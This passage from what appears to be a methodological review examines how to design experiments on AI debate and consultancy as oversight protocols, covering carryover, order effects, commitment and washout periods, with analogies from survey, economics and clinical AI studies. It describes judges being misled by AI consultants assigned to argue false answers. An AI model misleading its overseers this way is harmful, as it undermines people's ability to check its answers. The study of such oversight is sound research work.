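It is also unclear where the 24 baseline questions came from. Khan and colleagues had 200 usable questions, each from a different story, and used 191 of them in the first eight experiments. That left nine, so at least 15 of the baseline questions must have come from outside that pool or repeated something judges had seen. Familiar stories would make unassisted judgment easier, and questions chosen by looser difficulty criteria might too, so either would probably make the 60% baseline too high.

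The researchers could have avoided the fixed order by including unassisted judgment as a fifth protocol in the main test. Each judge would then have answered nine or ten questions under each protocol instead of about 12, and every protocol would have used the same questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* instead measures judges' beliefs about the topic before they receive any help, which avoids measuring the baseline late but still fixes the order.

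Experiment 10 had the same problem with timing. Judges were less accurate in debates between weaker models than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, which fits the claim that better debaters lead to better judgments. But the judges had answered well over 200 questions by then, and tiredness could also have lowered their accuracy. The gap between honest and dishonest consultants was also smaller, which is easier to explain by weaker experts than by tired judges. The better evidence for the claim comes from the language-model judges, which assessed debaters of varying strength and could not get tired.

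## Studies that give each judge one protocol

Khan and colleagues' judges had all practised both debate and consultancy before the main test, so experience with one protocol could have affected how they judged under the other. Randomly assigning each judge to a single protocol, for practice as well as testing, avoids this carryover.

### What remains when carryover is gone

Judges who use only one protocol can still improve or tire over their sessions, and the rate may differ between protocols. Suppose new judges get 80% of debates and 70% of consultancies right, and 50 sessions with the same protocol raise these figures to 82% and 76%. Debate then leads by ten points among new judges and by six among practised ones. The number of sessions per judge therefore affects the measured gap between protocols, even when carryover between them is impossible.

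Chance can also put the better judges in one group. Researchers have to weigh this loss of precision against the bias from a carryover gap.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the start. Suppose half of the consultancy judges are 85% accurate and half are 55% accurate, so the average is 70%. If 40% of the weaker judges find the work frustrating and leave, the average rises to about 74%. Debate's lead over consultancy then shrinks by about four points, although no judge has become more accurate. Excluding careless participants can distort the comparison in the same way if one protocol produces more of them.

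Many studies of this kind recruit members of the public for a single short session. Their results are more relevant to a developer who collects feedback from ordinary users than to one who plans to train overseers and employ them for months, because newcomers are still working out what the task is. To study experienced judges without carryover, researchers have to train a separate group for each protocol.

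### One session per person

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, gave each participant only one session, to prevent one debate from contaminating the next. The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507. The study had a five-by-two design, with five protocols and two kinds of prior belief:

- Consultancy.
- Debate, followed by a question on the point debated.
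- Debate, followed by a question on a related point.
- Debate, followed by a discussion with other participants.
- Debate, followed by a discussion with two language models.

To classify prior beliefs, the researchers asked participants to choose between a true and a false statement about a general topic, such as whether humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. Participants then answered a more specific question, for example whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and gave up. They answered again after a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a three-round consultancy with one copy.

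With ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41% to 58% (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). With consultancy, it went from 51% to 49%. A significant change in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differ. In a direct comparison, final accuracy was nine percentage points higher with debate, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24.

Debate leads by 19 points when gains in accuracy are compared, but ten of those points come from the debate group's lower starting accuracy, measured before anyone had received help. The other four groups all started between 50% and 52%. The debate group may have started lower because of unlucky guesses or harder questions.

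A fairer comparison matches judges by their first answer. The published percentages imply these counts of judges who finished with the correct answer:

| First answer | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| All judges | 53 of 92 (58%) | 39 of 80 (49%) |

If half of the judges in each group had started with the correct answer, debate would lead by about 14 points, with an interval from about zero to 27. All of this lead comes from judges who started with the correct answer. Debate helped these judges keep it, whereas many of those in consultancy abandoned it. Judges who started with the wrong answer did slightly better under consultancy, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

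The two discussion groups also help to estimate debate's benefit, because they read the same kind of debate before discussing it. Before any discussion, their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%. The ordinary debate group gained about 16 points, so the average gain across the three groups was about ten. Chance could explain the differences between the groups, and the average is probably a better estimate than 16 points. Discussion then changed accuracy little, from 63% to 62% among people and from 54% to 57% with the language models.

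The researchers also formed trios of judges who had read the same debate, then counted each trio's votes. Majority voting raised accuracy from 43% to 62.5%, and weighting the votes by confidence raised it from 46% to 65%. These figures come from the answers of people already in the three debate groups, not from judges assigned to a voting protocol.

A study can give each judge one protocol without assigning protocols at random. The researchers say they randomly assigned participants to questions within each topic, but their account of the procedure does not mention random assignment to protocols. Pay averaged £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the ordinary debate, and the researchers adjusted it during the study. This difference may have arisen only because consultancies took longer than expected. But if the groups signed up at different times or for different pay, they may have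 differed in more than their protocol.

Exclusions could also bias the results. The researchers removed people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and the check came after the debate or consultancy. If reading a debate made people more likely to fail than questioning a consultant did, the remaining debate judges would be more attentive on average than the remaining consultancy judges. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing attention before assigning the protocol.

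The intervals are wide largely because each judge gave only one answer. Such an experiment would need about 390 judges per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 50% and 60%.

### Two experiments against open consultancy

Consultancy is a weak baseline for debate when the consultant is wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments that instead used open consultancy, where an AI model argues for its own answer. The 2023 models were right on 75% of the questions. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, so trusting it was a reasonable strategy.

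In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 192 online participants to one of four groups. Half could question GPT-3.5 freely. The other half first read its arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate, and then questioned it. Within each half, the researchers told only some participants about a possible bonus for good questioning. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

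Participants who read both arguments got 73% right, compared with 69% for those who did not, but the benefit was not statistically significant. The bonus made no detectable difference. Across both groups, accuracy rose from 55% before help to 71% afterwards, significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's original answer.

The arguments did make people less deferential. Participants who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave the model's original answer, while the others raised theirs about fivefold. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments also improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. Each person saw only one such question, so the improvement had little effect on average accuracy. It would matter more to a developer who mainly worries about occasional serious errors.

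The second experiment comes closer to the work of a professional overseer. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers who had reliably completed a small version of the task and randomly assigned them to two groups. Each person answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online, or about 16 hours in total. One group also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

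The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without (*p* = 0.19). Based on the variation in scores between judges, the 95% interval extends only about two points either way, so a substantial benefit is unlikely. The researchers suggest that the lists may have distracted people from their own lines of inquiry. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

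Neither experiment found a protocol that beat open consultancy overall. Both tested simple forms of help rather than a full debate, so they don't show that debate would fail against the same opponent.

The second experiment also shows that separate groups can give a precise result. One reason is that each person gave 48 answers. Another is that most judges scored close to what they would have got by trusting GPT-4, so the standard deviation between judges was only four points in one group and six in the other. When judges differ this little, researchers gain less from using each one as their own control. Ten further people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and their standard deviation was 12 points. The researchers did not assign these ten at random, so their average of 73% is only a rough guide to what the others would have scored without AI.

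This precision cost about $90,000 before bonuses, since 106 judges each answered 48 questions at $17.50 per question. Each judge used the same protocol throughout, so the result applies to people who specialise in one protocol.

The researchers ran the second experiment in two waves and changed the instructions and pay in between. In the first wave, judges with the lists did slightly worse than the other group (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027). In the second, when everyone could earn $15 for each correct answer, they scored 75% against 74%. Both groups took part in both waves, so the changes applied equally to both, unlike at New York University, where the researchers added protocols along the way.

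Dropout was also low. The researchers planned for 70 people in the first wave, and 67 finished it. They removed unreliable workers before assigning the rest to groups, which is safer than excluding them afterwards. However, they allowed substitutions, and at least one participant passed the task to somebody else. A substitute who starts halfway through has had less practice than the data suggest.

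### Shared judges in the controversial-claims study

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debate sessions on claims about COVID-19, with 68 participants. According to the appendix on recruitment, the same people did both protocols in a fixed order, although a diagram showing the protocols side by side could suggest separate groups. All 68 judges completed consultancies first, averaging 6.6 each. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, and these judges averaged 8.8 debates each.

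Judges were right in 70% of debates and 60% of consultancies. Consultancy always came first, so debate's ten-point lead includes any benefit of practice and anything else judges carried over from consultancy. Judges had practised on only seven consultancies of about 11 minutes each, but people may learn most in their first few sessions, so an effect of a few points is plausible. Judges who had been misled by a consultant might also have read the debates more sceptically. Fatigue or boredom would have reduced debate's lead.

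The choice of judges could also have exaggerated debate's lead. The researchers selected people who had engaged thoughtfully and expressed their reasoning well during the consultancies. If the 17 judges they left out did a quarter of the consultancies and got half of them right, the other 51 scored 63% in consultancy, and debate's lead would be about seven points.

Before receiving help, judges were 63.2% accurate in debates and 61.4% accurate in consultancies. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests the selected judges were not much better at assessing claims on their own. However, careful reasoning probably matters more once judges have arguments to assess. One of the statistical models includes a term for each participant, which partly adjusts for the selection, but it has no term for the order of the protocols.

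The researchers have released their data, so it should be possible to compare the 51 judges' debates with their own consultancies. This would remove the difference in who took part but not the effect of order. It might also slightly understate debate's lead, because if some judges were selected partly because their consultancies had happened to go well, their average consultancy score would be a little too high.

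Judges may also have seen some claims twice. The researchers assigned each participant at most 15 claims, but a selected judge who did the average number of consultancies and debates would have completed 15.4 sessions. They do not say whether a claim from a judge's consultancies could reappear in a debate, or whether the limit applied separately to each stage. Judges' accuracy before receiving help rose only slightly, which suggests that remembering earlier claims made little difference.

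Debate's ten-point lead is close to the estimates of nine and 14 points from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, in which each judge used only one protocol. This makes it less likely that order alone produced the lead. But the topics and AI models also differed, and the intervals in the newer study are too wide to rule out an order effect of several points.

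### Answers before and after help

In all of these experiments, judges answered once before getting help and again afterwards. So even though each judge used only one protocol, the experiments still compare unassisted and assisted answers from the same judge, and the unassisted answer always comes first.

Recording an answer may make people reluctant to change it. If so, judges who start with the wrong answer will benefit less from help. Giving a first answer could also improve the second by making judges read the question carefully or notice what they don't know. Some judges would do better on a second attempt even without help, and a before-and-after comparison would include that improvement in the protocol's estimated effect.

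Judges in these experiments were willing to change their minds. In the COVID-19 study, they abandoned their first answer in about 60% of the sessions in which the consultant argued against it. Some judges might still have kept an answer only because they had already recorded it.

Commitment could also affect debate and consultancy differently, because one expert in a debate always defends the judge's first answer, while the only expert in a consultancy may oppose it. Judges in the October 2026 study changed their answer after 25% of ordinary debates and 43% of consultancies, as we might expect if an advocate makes it easier to stick with a first answer. Commitment alone would preserve wrong answers as well as correct ones, but debate also helped judges tell which answers to keep. They kept 89% of their correct answers and 65% of their wrong ones after debate, compared with 56% and 59% after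 consultancy.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, one debate group gave its final answer to a related question instead of the original one, so these judges had no earlier answer to defend. They scored 58%, almost exactly the same as judges who answered the original question again. This is only weak evidence that commitment doesn't matter, because the debate was less directly relevant to the new question, which could have offset any benefit from answering a fresh question.

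A direct test would randomly assign some judges to skip the first answer. If they scored the same after help as the other judges, committing to an answer first probably doesn't matter on average. Another group could answer twice without help, to measure the value of a second attempt.

An AI's answer can similarly influence what a judge does next. In the second experiment in *Confirmation bias*, judges gave a probability at the start, after reading GPT-4's answer, and after their own research. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. They may have taken evidence for any part of its argument as support for the conclusion. All 106 judges saw the answer before doing their research, so the experiment can't show how much less confident they would have been in the opposite order.

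According to *Confirmation bias*, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) that people who could talk to a language model outperformed both unassisted people and the model alone. It is unclear from that account whether the same people also answered the same questions unassisted. If they did, commitment to a first answer could have affected the comparison.

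A reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* suggests another explanation for part of Bowman and colleagues' result. On factual questions, participants were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Some may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. Asking for an unassisted answer first might encourage this strategy, because it makes people consider how sure they are before they see any help.

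AI judges avoid both commitment and carryover between protocols if researchers clear the context before each judgment. But they can't show how people learn or tire, or even how people will respond to a single debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a difference that was not quite significant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had language models judge the same claims as the human judges. Without instructions to imitate a particular person, the models agreed with the human verdict in 68% of debates but only 52% of consultancies, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Giving the models the judges' demographic details and beliefs raised agreement in consultancy to 65%.

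## Experiments that measured carryover directly

A researcher can measure carryover by randomly varying the order of two tasks, or by giving some people both tasks and others only one. None of the oversight experiments with human judges described so far reports either comparison, but researchers in other fields have made such comparisons. Most of their tasks involve giving an opinion or making a quick decision, so the results are only a rough guide to what happens when judges spend weeks learning to question experts.

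### Survey experiments with one answer or two

Survey researchers often test how the wording of a question changes people's opinions. Usually, each person sees one version and answers once. In a repeated-measures design, each person answers twice. They may answer both versions of the question, as a judge might work under two protocols, or answer the same question before and after reading something, as a judge might answer before and after getting help.

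*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared these designs in six studies. The repeated-measures designs tended to give the same results as the usual design and were much more precise. The usual design needed about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, while repeated-measures designs needed 200 to 600, depending on how strongly a person's two answers were correlated.

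The paper influenced how political scientists design experiments. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, counted at least 88 studies that had cited it to justify repeated measures. They then repeated the comparison with 13,163 American adults, recruited through three survey companies. Each person took part in six short experiments, giving one answer in two of them, chosen at random, and two answers in each of the other four.

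In three of the experiments, people who gave two answers saw both versions of the question. The table shows how much more support the first version received than the second, on a 0 to 100 scale. The figure before each arrow comes from people who saw one version, and the figure after it from people who saw both.

| Versions compared | AmeriSpeak | Prolific | Lucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on "assistance to the poor" or on "welfare" | 20.2 → 15.9 | 16.5 → 11.0 | 16.9 → 13.5 |
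| Affirmative action for women or for racial minorities | 9.5 → 7.9 | 9.4 → 5.3 | 9.4 → 7.9 |
| Opioid clinic two miles away or a quarter of a mile away | 11.3 → 10.1 | 7.1 → 12.6 | 4.7 → 5.0 |

In seven of these nine comparisons, the effect was smaller among people who saw both versions. Across all six experiments, it was smaller with repeated measures in 16 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 20% (95% interval 11.5% to 28.5%).

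The evidence is weaker for the three experiments in the table, which are the most relevant to reusing judges. Seeing both versions reduced the effect by an average of 15% (*p* = 0.15), with an interval from about 35% smaller to 5% larger. Much of the uncertainty comes from the clinic experiment on Prolific, where seeing both versions made the effect much larger. Without that result, the average reduction is 23%, which is statistically significant.

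Leaving out the jump on Prolific because it looks unusual is risky, since it may have a real cause. People who see both distances may realise the question is about distance and give it more weight. But the effect barely grew on Lucid and shrank slightly on AmeriSpeak, so the jump could also be chance.

### Why the two survey studies differ

Both studies recommend repeated measures for most purposes. Their results differ on whether asking people twice changes the estimated effect, possibly because their sample sizes differ.

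In the welfare experiment by Clifford and colleagues, about 450 people saw both wordings and a similar number saw only one. The difference between the two designs had a standard error of about 0.08 on the three-point scale. If seeing both wordings had reduced a true effect of 0.35 to the 0.28 they found, the experiment would have had only about a 15% chance of detecting the reduction. Their foreign aid experiment showed a smaller effect with repeated measures, but the difference was not significant.

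Even samples of more than 4,000 people were too small to give reliable results individually. Only five of the 18 comparisons by Jordan and colleagues showed a significant reduction, and one, the clinic experiment on Prolific, showed a significant increase. The reduction became clear when the researchers combined the comparisons. A single oversight experiment is very unlikely to detect such an effect. If carryover reduced a ten-point lead for debate to a pooled lead of eight, the gap would be −4 points, and the 40-judge experiment described earlier would detect it about 11% of the time.

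A reduction of 15% would turn a true ten-point lead into a pooled lead of 8.5, implying a gap of −3 points. Ignoring direction, that gap is 0.35 times the pooled lead. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang found the same average ratio across published studies. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that gaps of about a third of the effect are common in surveys.

Repeated measures can still be a good choice despite a bias of this size. Jordan and colleagues simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations, assuming that repeated measures shrank the effect by 20% and halved the standard error. With about 400 people, the average error was 0.079 for the usual design and 0.052 for repeated measures. With about 1,600, the two errors were almost equal. A later version of the paper, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*,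 recommends repeated measures for "many" applications instead of "most".

The same trade-off applies to judges. If scores vary as in the earlier 40-judge example and pooling the periods understates a ten-point lead by two points, pooling is still more accurate overall than using the first period alone with fewer than about 75 judges. Researchers with 20 or 30 trained judges would therefore be right to pool if they expected a gap no larger than those in surveys, but not if the gap were twice as large.

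### Does a first answer weaken the effect of help?

The other three survey experiments are relevant to oversight studies that record a judge's answer both before and after help. Jordan and colleagues let some people skip the first answer, which no oversight study described so far has done.

In one experiment, some people learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget. In the AmeriSpeak sample, this raised support for foreign aid by 8.9 points among people who answered only once and by 6.5 points among those who had already given an opinion. Across the three experiments and three samples, giving an opinion first reduced the effect by an average of 21% (*p* = 0.003).

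If giving a first answer limited judges' gains in the same way, it would also shrink the difference between protocols. Suppose debate would raise accuracy by 16 points and consultancy by 6. If asking for a first answer cut both gains by a fifth, to 12.8 and 4.8 points, debate's lead would fall from 10 points to 8. The before-and-after studies would then slightly understate the advantage debate would have among judges who had not first committed to an answer.

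People may have wanted to stay consistent with their first answer. To investigate this, Jordan and colleagues asked people whether their opinion had changed since the first question. The effect was 54% smaller with repeated measures among people who described the change (or lack of it) correctly, and 2% smaller among everyone else. But the researchers asked this after the treatment, and the treatment itself made people more likely to change their answer and then misreport the change. They warn that sorting people this way could produce the same pattern without any pressure to be consistent.

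Many people had also forgotten their first answer. About 30% changed their answer, and half of those said they hadn't. A judge who has just spent ten minutes on a debate about a single question probably remembers their first answer better than these respondents did, so any pressure to be consistent could be stronger. But judges are looking for a correct answer, and are often paid for finding it, which could weaken that pressure. The survey respondents were giving opinions on foreign aid, which have no correct answer.

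Repeating a question may not always shrink effects. McDonald and Hanmer (2023), in *Evaluating methods for examining the relative persuasiveness of policy arguments*, set out two opposite predictions. People might anchor on their first opinion, which would make arguments look less persuasive, or a second question might invite them to revise it, which would make arguments look more persuasive. In an oversight experiment, a judge who sees the question again after a debate might likewise take the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

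Putting more questions between the two answers didn't reduce the bias. Jordan and colleagues expected it to fade as people forgot their first answer, but each extra item reduced the measured effect by about another 1.4% of its average size. People with a longer gap had also answered more of the other repeated questions, which might explain this. Most people finished the whole survey in five to ten minutes, so the study didn't test gaps of days or weeks.

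Tiredness doesn't seem to matter much in surveys either. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports five surveys with 15,159 people that randomly varied where questions appeared, which made little difference. That is some evidence against large period effects in a short task, but a judge who reads long transcripts for weeks has much more opportunity to tire or improve.

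The surveys are a better model for before-and-after answers than for moving from debate to consultancy. A judge who switches protocols gets a new question about a new story, and so has no earlier answer to be consistent with. The judge can also carry over a skill, which survey respondents have little chance to acquire. The surveys therefore show that gaps of this size occur, but not which protocol would benefit.

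### Decisions about other people's earnings

In the spectator task, which economists use to study views about fairness, a person decides whether to redistribute money between two other people who earned unequal amounts. The inequality comes from either merit or luck. In *Carry-over effects in the within-subject spectator task*, Dezső, Ertl and colleagues (2026) studied a version in which each spectator decided about both kinds of inequality, in random order. Spectators redistributed less in their second choice, whichever kind came second.

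If the drop is the same for merit and luck, it is a period effect, and counterbalancing removes it from the average difference between the two conditions. But economists also use the two choices to sort individuals into types. Someone who equalises earnings from luck but not from merit counts as a meritocrat, while someone who equalises both counts as an egalitarian. Each person makes the choices in only one order, so counterbalancing can't correct any one person's classification.

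Suppose a spectator would equalise inequality due to luck or merit if asked about either alone, but is less willing to redistribute a second time. This egalitarian equalises only the inequality that comes first. The spectator therefore looks like a meritocrat when luck comes first, but makes choices that are hard to reconcile with any common view of fairness when merit comes first. Dezső and colleagues found that the mix of spectator types varied with the order.

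Oversight researchers would have the same problem if they tried to identify which judges benefit from debate. In the earlier worked example, debate helped every new judge by ten points, but judges who started with debate showed no benefit, and those who started with consultancy showed a benefit of 14 points. A researcher who compared each judge's two scores would conclude that debate helps only half of the judges.

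Dezső and colleagues cannot tell whether the drop comes from repeated choices or from the contrast between merit and luck. Both explanations could apply to judges. A consultancy may seem to lack substance after a debate because the judge has seen what an opponent can add, or the judge may be less engaged the second time. The task resembles judging in that a third party decides between two people's claims. But it has no correct answer and involves only two decisions, so it can't show what happens when judges learn.

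### First impressions of AI systems

Early experience could affect how far a judge in consultancy trusts the single expert. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested how early experience affected trust in an image classifier. The classifier's overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some people saw its errors at the beginning and others at the end. Among people who knew the subject, those who saw errors early trusted the system less from then on, while those who saw correct answers first adjusted their trust as they went. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they couldn't recognise its errors.

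Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) looked at reliance more directly in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems*. Participants used an AI tool that recognises activities in cooking videos to check whether cooks had followed a set of kitchen rules. Some started with rules the tool handled well and others with rules it handled badly. People who saw the tool's strengths first deferred to it more and made significantly more errors than people who saw its weaknesses first. The second group relied more on themselves but underestimated what the tool could do.

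These tasks are closer to consultancy than the surveys are, because people had to decide when to accept an AI system's answer. The important differences are that the tool wasn't arguing for an assigned answer and that participants could watch the video themselves, whereas a judge can't read the story. Ignoring a bad tool helps only if you can do the task without it, and Khan and colleagues' judges got just 60% of questions right unassisted.

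Carryover could be unequal if judges who start with debate, where one expert is always wrong, become warier of the consultants they see later. But wariness alone makes a judge reject honest consultants as well as dishonest ones. It improves accuracy only if the judge was too trusting before, or if it leads the judge to ask better questions.

Counterbalancing the protocols also leaves to chance whether a judge's first few consultants are honest. If researchers assign each consultant's side by a coin flip, about five judges in a group of 20 will start with three honest consultants or three dishonest ones. This doesn't bias the average in a large experiment, but it adds noise to a small one. Researchers could reduce the noise by starting every judge with the same mix of honest and dishonest consultants, in a varied order. They could also test for the effect of first impressions, without recruiting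 more judges, by comparing judges who started with different mixes.

Feedback probably affects carryover too, because an early error can change a judge's trust only if the judge finds out about it. The New York University judges always found out, but a judge in Khan and colleagues' main test could trust several dishonest consultants in a row without learning that they were dishonest.

### Supervising AI coding agents

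*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that helps software developers supervise several AI coding agents at once. The tool shows which tasks depend on each other, records each agent's work, and alerts the developer when an agent needs attention. Sixteen developers each worked on two small projects in an 80-minute session, one with the tool and one without. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of four, which balanced the order of the conditions and which project was paired with each. On average, developers completed 5.7 of six coding tasks with the tool and 4.2 without it.

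Long and colleagues then checked for order effects by comparing ratings from the first and second halves of the session. They combined survey items into five scores on a seven-point scale, covering mental load, awareness, planning, control and usability. The average changes ranged from −0.33 to +0.27 points, and none was significant. They warn that the sample was too small for this to rule out learning or carryover.

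The warning is justified. Judging from the variation in the scores, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a change only if it was at least about 0.7 points for control and 1.5 for mental load. The tool raised developers' ratings of their own efficiency by 1.7 points, and the study could easily have missed an order effect half that size. The five comparisons also covered only the developers' ratings, not the number of tasks they completed.

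Comparing average ratings from the two periods also doesn't measure the carryover gap, and a larger sample wouldn't fix that. Half of the developers used the tool in each period, so the comparison gives the period effect plus the average of the two carryovers. Suppose that using the tool first raises a later rating without it by one point, and that working without the tool first lowers a later rating with it by one point. The average rating would be the same in both periods, but the pooled estimate would understate the tool's benefit by one point. To look for this, the researchers would have to compare ratings with and without the tool separately in each period. In this example, the tool's advantage would be two points smaller in the second period than in the first.

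A plausible reason to expect a gap is that developers watched a five-minute video about planning, separating and monitoring parallel work before using the tool. Those who used the tool first could still apply this advice when they later worked without it, since they were free to plan with the coding assistant, take notes and keep each agent's files separate. Those who started without the tool had not yet seen the video. The researchers gave each participant a new account with no chat history, which prevented carryover in the software but not carryover from what the developers had learned.

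Debate might similarly teach judges what to ask a lone consultant. The participants were also supervising AI systems that work faster than a person can follow, which is part of the problem oversight protocols are meant to solve. But they were tracking progress, not deciding which of two answers was true, and the researchers did not require them to review the code. The study is more useful as an example of how to test for order effects than as an estimate of their size, because a test with 16 people can show little.

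### The argument over unequal transfer

Psychologists debated these problems long before anyone tested AI oversight. They called carryover "transfer", and called it asymmetrical when moving from task A to task B had a different effect from moving from B to A. Poulton and Freeman (1966) argued in *Unwanted Asymmetrical Transfer Effects with Balanced Experimental Designs* that balancing the order does not remove the bias from asymmetrical transfer, which is the same problem as the carryover gap.

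Poulton extended the criticism in 1973, in *Unwanted Range Effects from Using Within-Subject Experimental Designs*. People who meet several conditions may respond to each one partly by comparing it with the others. A moderately loud noise, for example, seems quieter to someone who has also heard very loud ones. Poulton therefore wanted researchers to check their within-subject results against separate groups. Range effects can occur without learning, and randomizing the order doesn't prevent them because everyone eventually meets the whole range.

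Greenwald (1976) gave the best-known reply in *Within-Subjects Designs: To Use or Not to Use?* He accepted that practice, carryover and awareness of the differences between conditions can all affect results. But people in separate groups also respond in a context, set by the one condition they meet and whatever they bring with them. He argued that researchers should choose the design whose context is closest to the situation they want to study. On this view, a ten-point lead for one protocol among judges who use both is the right answer for an organisation whose staff will use both, rather than a biased version of some purer number.

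Comparing ratings from separate groups can even give absurd results when people choose their own standard of comparison. In *How to Show That 9 > 221* (1999), Birnbaum asked people to rate how large a number was. One group gave 9 a higher average rating than another group gave 221, presumably because people compared 9 with single digits and 221 with much larger numbers. Anyone who had rated both would have put them in the right order.

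In oversight experiments, the strength of each argument depends on what the researchers measure. Accuracy is scored against an external standard, so scores are comparable even if each judge sees only one protocol, and the main concern is Poulton and Freeman's unequal transfer. Ratings of trust, difficulty or helpfulness have no such standard. A judge may rate consultancy as easy if it is the only protocol they have seen, but as hard if they have also seen debate. Khan and colleagues' annotators, who said that debates were easier to judge, could at least compare the two protocols directly, which separate groups could not have done.

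## Washout periods in studies of clinicians using AI

Researchers can try to remove carryover, rather than measure it, by using a washout. This is a gap between two treatments that gives the first one's effects time to fade. The idea comes from drug trials, where researchers can base the length of the gap on the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. By convention, they often wait five half-lives, which leaves about 3% of the drug. For a drug with a half-life of 12 hours, that means two and a half days.

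No similar calculation exists for judges. They probably recover from a tiring session within a day or two, and they gradually forget the details of particular cases. But a judge who has learned to ask what a consultant is leaving out may still do so a year later.

Even in medicine, few researchers explain the length of the washout they choose. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* (Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 36 trials in which each patient received both a treatment and a control. All 18 drug trials had a washout, ranging from one day to 12 weeks, but only two based its length on how long the drug stays in the body. The other 18 trials tested treatments such as exercise and brain stimulation. Nine of these had no washout, and the other nine had one but gave no reason for its length.

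One of the exercise trials shows that a learned skill can last. Sixteen patients had three months of balance training and a period of usual care, in one order or the other, with no washout between them. The table shows their average scores on a balance test, where higher is better.

| Order | At the start | After period 1 | After period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training first | 21.4 | 25.0 (training) | 24.1 (usual care) |
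| Usual care first | 20.6 | 20.2 (usual care) | 22.3 (training) |

Patients who trained first still had three quarters of their improvement at the end of usual care. Training therefore outperformed usual care by 4.8 points in the first period but by only 1.5 points when both periods are pooled. With so few patients, chance may explain some of this difference, although Sparrow and colleagues found significant carryover. A washout might not have helped much, because usual care was already a long break from training.

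### Reading the same scans twice

Studies of medical AI often ask clinicians to diagnose the same cases with and without AI help. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a typical example. The researchers randomly divided brain scans into two sets. In the first session, each of nine readers examined one set with the AI's annotations and the other without. After at least four weeks (45 days on average), they examined all the scans again, this time with the AI's annotations on the other set.

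Each reader has then seen every scan both ways, so differences in difficulty between scans cancel out. However, readers may remember a scan the second time they see it, and the washout is mainly meant to give them time to forget it.

Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, examined 29 studies of clinicians working with and without machine-learning tools. They counted 12 (41.4%) that used a crossover design but cited only ten. In at least three of those ten, every clinician worked without the tool first and then with it after a gap, so the order was not counterbalanced.

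Washouts lasted two to six hours in one study and up to two months in others. Nuutinen and Leskelä cite a recommendation of at least two weeks, but warn that clinicians may remember difficult cases for much longer. They also warn against waiting too long, because clinicians can gain experience or change their criteria for a diagnosis in the meantime. Counterbalancing, unlike a fixed order, cancels such a change if it affects both groups equally.

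Other fields have not settled on a washout length either. *Technical and Diagnostic Issues in Whole Slide Imaging Published Validation Studies* covers 45 studies that compared diagnoses from glass slides with those from digital images. Washouts ranged from seven days to two years, and 13 studies did not report one. In *Bringing light to the reading room*, a study of how lighting affects the reading of brain scans, the researchers waited more than six months because earlier research had found that radiologists recognise repeated images.

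### How much radiologists remember

Fink, Römer and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of memory directly in *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*. Radiologists read ten chest X-rays without knowing that a memory test would follow. At least a day later, they saw 12 more, six of which came from patients in the first session. The median gap between sessions was 34.9 hours.

The 33 radiologists in the main analysis said they remembered 50.0% of the repeat patients, but also 20.2% of the new ones. If they guessed as often about repeat patients they had forgotten as about new ones, they truly remembered about 37% of the repeat patients. Radiologists who returned later did not recognise fewer patients, but most came back within four days, so the study provides little evidence about gaps of several weeks.

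Memory in a typical reading study could be better or worse than this. The repeat X-rays were follow-up images of the same patients, which are probably harder to recognise than identical ones. But only 33 of the 76 radiologists who finished had complete data, and they may have been more attentive than the rest.

Recognising a scan matters only if it changes the diagnosis. A reader who remembers where the AI marked an aneurysm may later find it without help, which would make the AI look less useful. If the unaided reading comes first, the AI-assisted reading is the reader's second look at the scan, which would make the AI look more useful.

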